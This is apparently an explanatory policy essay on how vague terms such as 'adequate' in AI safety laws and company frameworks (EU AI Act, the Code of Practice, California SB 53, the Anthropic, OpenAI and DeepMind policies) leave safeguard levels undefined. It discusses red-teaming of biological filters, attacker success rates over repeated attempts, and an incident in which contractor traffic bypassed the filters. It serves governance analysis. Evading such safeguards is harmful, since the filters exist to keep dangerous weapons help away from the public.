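Most AI safety rules require safeguards that are "appropriate", "adequate" or "sufficient", and whoever applies the rule has to decide what that word means. A developer may have to convince a regulator that it has enough safeguards even if it never measures them.

A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is typical. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an image generator never intended for this use still breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. The law's explanatory recitals list examples of safeguards,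 including cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection, but don't specify how many a company needs.

Suppose an image generator with refusal training produces a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, and an output filter would cut this to once in 10,000. If users make a million attempts a year, the filter reduces the number of forbidden images from 1,000 to 100. The requirement's wording does not settle whether refusal training alone is enough. One lawyer could call it adequate because it works 99.9% of the time, while another could argue that a system that still produces 1,000 forbidden images a year does not reliably prevent them.

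### Biological weapons in three company policies

Companies' own policies leave similar room for interpretation. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues tabulated twelve frontier safety frameworks, but Anthropic and Meta have since replaced theirs. The comparison below uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), and OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026.

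| Company | What triggers extra safeguards | What the company then requires | What would show that they suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, rewards for finding weaknesses, and security controls | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
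| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" capability, which for biology concerns help to "novice" actors | Safeguards whose level and type an internal advisory group recommends | A judgement that the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level, which for these weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors" | Safeguards and security suited to that level | A safety case, approved by an internal body, that the risk is acceptable |

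The three triggers look similar because they all concern people with limited skills or resources, but the requirements differ more. Anthropic names a minimum standard for its filters, while OpenAI relies on its advisers to recommend safeguards for each model. None of the three sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk.

The safeguards on the invented assistant from the section on safety cases removed about 71% of the risk it would otherwise have added, so a company might well say it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. But the protected assistant still raised the number of successful attacks from 0.175 to 0.3 a year, also by about 71%, so a critic might well say attackers had become "significantly more likely" to succeed. The same product could pass one company's test and fail another's even if both companies agreed on the facts.

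The thresholds that trigger safeguards are also vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but ailabwatch still found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

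Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as those in the table, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends stricter safeguards for the industry, which even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get past reliably.

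Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unless other developers do too. It argues that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Someone comparing companies therefore has to check whether a sentence is a commitment, a plan or a recommendation.

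### Who is the attacker?

A safeguard that stops a curious student may not stop a trained virologist, so a claim that safeguards are enough means little without a description of the attacker. Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected these descriptions from twelve developers' policies as of April 2026.

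Some companies describe the attacker fairly specifically. Microsoft gives a PhD-level education as its example of an expert. The start-up Magic describes a cyberattacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and \$1 million of computing power. Meta's April 2026 framework refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and "high-skilled actors" for biological and similar weapons. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe the attacker for these risks.

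Zhang points out that companies also have to choose how many attempts to assume an attacker gets, and asks whether five or 100 is more realistic. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. An attacker has about a 5% chance of getting past it at least once in five attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. Two companies could use the same filter, both describe their attacker as "determined", and publish attack success rates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

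The comparison covers only published wording. A company may use a more precise description internally than it publishes, partly because a detailed account of what its tests cover could help an attacker.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted it, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

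The Code's safety chapter follows the standard cycle of assessing risks, adding safeguards and assessing again until the risks are acceptable. A developer must go through this cycle at least once before putting a model on the market.

A company has to apply "appropriate" safeguards, meaning those that make the risk acceptable, and it writes the criteria for acceptable risk itself. The number of safeguards it needs therefore depends on those criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise notes that developers set their own acceptable level of risk.

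The Code limits this freedom. A company has to define measurable risk tiers in advance, describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and justify these decisions to the EU's AI Office. It must give the office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. Companies will also often have to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. A company would have great difficulty defending a usage policy as its only safeguard.

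A company can use a measurable tier, such as "the model answers 80% of these virology questions correctly", to decide when to add safeguards, but the tier does not show how much harm the model would cause with those safeguards in place. The Code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but allows them to express the estimate in words, as a score or as a probability. If one company reported a "moderate" risk and another reported a 0.1% to 1% yearly chance of a given amount of damage, both would comply with the format rules, but nobody could tell which risk was larger.

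Developers must also leave an appropriate safety margin for uncertainty, for example because their tests may have missed some of a model's abilities or because attackers may find a way around a safeguard. Suppose two companies each set their limit at the point where a model enables 10% of novices to complete a dangerous task. If the first company thinks its tests could understate the true figure by a factor of two, it should act when a test shows 5%. The second, more cautious company might assume a factor of ten and act at 1%. A model that scored 3% would then need extra safeguards only at the second company.

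METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework for developers that includes a section on safety margins. This could lead companies towards similar wording, but the Code lets each developer word its own tiers.

The AI Office can now challenge these choices. The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Later that August, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another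 about copyright and training data. If a reply is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

A company may also comply without the Code. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers either to sign it or to meet the requirements of its chapters in another way. The office's decisions on individual companies could eventually give "appropriate" a more settled meaning, much as court cases have done for "reasonably practicable" in Britain. By October the office was still reviewing replies to its first requests.

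### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate. Developers must follow this framework and report serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to \$1 million per violation.

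California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than \$1 billion of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Developers under this law have to disclose their approach and stick to it, while developers under the EU Code have to argue that their risk is acceptable.

A disclosure law can make precise promises riskier than vague ones, unless customers or investors reward precision. For example, a company that promises to block 99.9% of dangerous requests breaks its framework if it blocks only 99%, but a company with worse filters probably does not break its framework if it promised only "appropriate" ones.

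Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their main safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its main policy and deals with California's definition elsewhere. This separation is sensible, but a promise in one document may not carry the same legal weight as a promise in the other.

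Congress was considering three main proposals in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

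These bills would change who decides whether safeguards are sufficient. With prior approval, one agency would decide for every company before release. That should reduce the variation in how companies read the requirement, even if the agency never published a numerical threshold. With liability, courts would decide case by case after harm occurred, and companies would have to guess beforehand what a court would accept.

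### Grades from outside

Outside assessors have compared the frameworks and mostly found them too vague. The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable and link them to levels of risk.

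The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, under 37 headings, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The evidence predates Anthropic's July policy, but the criticism still applies because that policy also relies on words such as "significantly".

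The grades reflect how companies describe and organise their safety work more than how much risk that work removes. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the reviewers agreed. Companies that publish more also give reviewers more to credit. Mistral has signed the EU Code but received an F for its framework, and the institute urged it to publish a full one. The F is a fair judgement of Mistral's openness but weaker evidence about its safeguards, because the AI Office may have seen documents that the reviewers had not.

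A second index might well rank the companies differently. Zhang cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance. Their ratings had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and more than a third of the divergence came from the agencies' choices about what to include. AI safety raters have at least as much freedom to choose what they include.

Ziosi and colleagues searched the published literature for open problems at each stage of risk management, including how developers set and apply thresholds for acceptable risk. They sorted the problems into gaps in scientific knowledge, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to do what people already agree on. These distinctions are useful here because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. A regulator cannot simply order companies to calculate the chance of an AI-assisted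 epidemic precisely, because nobody knows how, but companies could agree on a definition of "novice" as soon as next month.

The review did not grade companies or propose solutions. It describes its list of problems as illustrative, and warns that an area with few entries may be one that researchers have not explored.

### Filters that were switched off

When a rule does not specify what a safeguard has to achieve, an auditor can most easily check whether it exists. Anthropic's biological filters are an example of how misleading that check can be.

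Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from the contractors who rated and tested its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the company's own Risk Report for the details. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

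Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. So the gap may have done little harm, though an automated search can miss high-risk transcripts.

During those eleven months, an auditor who asked whether Anthropic had biological filters would have been told, truthfully, that it did. The filters might also have done very well in a red-team test on the public product. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to send a test request through every route into the model, including the one for contractors.

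About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Under its policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company also plans to have outside reviewers assess the reasoning and risk estimates in its Risk Reports. These reviews could address outcomes, but the policy requires them only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that reviewers would consider important, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The filter failure became public because Anthropic has to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, which is a point in favour of disclosure rules.

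Better evidence is available for some safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and outside bounty hunters who attacked the same biological filters between April and September 2026. The company wanted the system to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined, and announced in October that it had met this goal. An auditor could ask every developer for results from a similar system. Those results would still measure how hard the filters are to beat, and someone would have to decide what level of difficulty is sufficient.

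### Strict and lenient competitors

A company that interprets a safety requirement strictly spends more on filters, refuses more customers and releases its models later than a competitor that interprets the same requirement leniently. The competitor also gains some of the customers the strict company turned away.

It may pick up the attackers too. Suppose that two companies offer equally capable models. The strict one stops 90% of attackers and the lenient one stops 50%. If everyone whom the strict company stops then tries the lenient one, and the safeguards fail independently, the share of attackers who eventually get help is:

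$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

The strict company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, but 55% still get help from one company or the other. Raising the strict company's figure to 99% would lower that share only to 50.5%, while raising the lenient company's figure to 90% would lower it to 19%. A regulator who wants to reduce total risk should therefore usually press the company with the most lenient reading to strengthen its safeguards.

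*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is easier to justify when companies have a common measure for comparing safeguards. Without one, a company under commercial pressure has to judge whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a financial interest in deciding they are not.

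### The case for discretion

A fixed list of required safeguards would leave less room for interpretation, but it would suit some models badly. An output filter, for example, adds little protection to a model that people can download and run without it. A hospital's AI research assistant may need to discuss toxins that a homework helper can refuse to mention.

A list also goes out of date quickly. If a regulator had required Anthropic's 2025 design of separate filters for questions and answers, companies might have had to keep using about 24% extra computing, even though a later design needed roughly 1% and appeared at least as strong. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows for this by encouraging developers to find more efficient ways to reach equal or better safety. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will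 need, so it prefers to ask for strong arguments. It concedes that developers may then disagree widely about what counts as good protection.

Discretion also lets a company loosen its own safeguards when they are too strict. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that in August 2026 Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. A regulator would probably have taken much longer to approve the change, and biologists would have lost useful help in the meantime.

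Outsiders cannot judge that decision from the 85% figure alone. Suppose the filter used to block 10,000 requests a day and now blocks 1,500. If the 8,500 requests it no longer blocks are all harmless, the company gave up no safety. If 1% of them are dangerous, 85 dangerous requests a day now get past this filter, and the effect depends on how many the other safeguards stop.

These are good reasons to let companies choose their safeguards, but much weaker reasons to let each company choose how much risk the public should bear. At present AI developers largely choose both. A regulator could instead set a limit on the risk and let developers decide how to meet it, as aviation authorities do when they set a maximum rate of catastrophic failures without telling engineers which parts to use.

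### What a common measure would change

If regulators required every developer to report the same quantity for biological misuse, such as the yearly number of extra successful attacks by novices, they would have to define a novice. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A standard novice might be one person with an undergraduate science degree, \$30,000 and six months. Regulators would also have to specify the number of attempts and what novices would use without the model, such as the internet and AI models that are already public.

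These definitions would remove the variation that comes from wording. "Moderate" risk would mean the same thing at every company, and companies could not treat a test with five attempts as equivalent to one with 100. They could adopt the definitions before anyone can estimate the number of attacks well, because using the same standard novice would make red-team results easier to compare.

A common measure would not make the estimates agree. Chemical engineers who calculated the same accident frequencies got results that differed by large factors, and AI analysts probably would too. Regulators could reduce the differences by giving every company the same assumptions about things it cannot observe, such as how many people attempt an attack. But if those assumptions were wrong, every company's estimate would be wrong in the same direction.

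It also wouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued for common risk tiers based on expected harm, each with its own required safeguards. Two companies whose models posed the same estimated risk would then face the same requirements. Somebody would still have to set the boundaries between tiers, and one company's model could cause more total harm than another's because more people use it. A limit per user would let the largest companies add the most risk, while a limit per company would restrict the most popular products most.

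Some variation in safeguards should remain. A company that sells only to verified laboratories may need fewer filters than one that serves the public, and an open-weight developer may have to do more before release because it can do little afterwards. With a common measure of risk, each could justify its safeguards by showing that the remaining risk was within the same limit.
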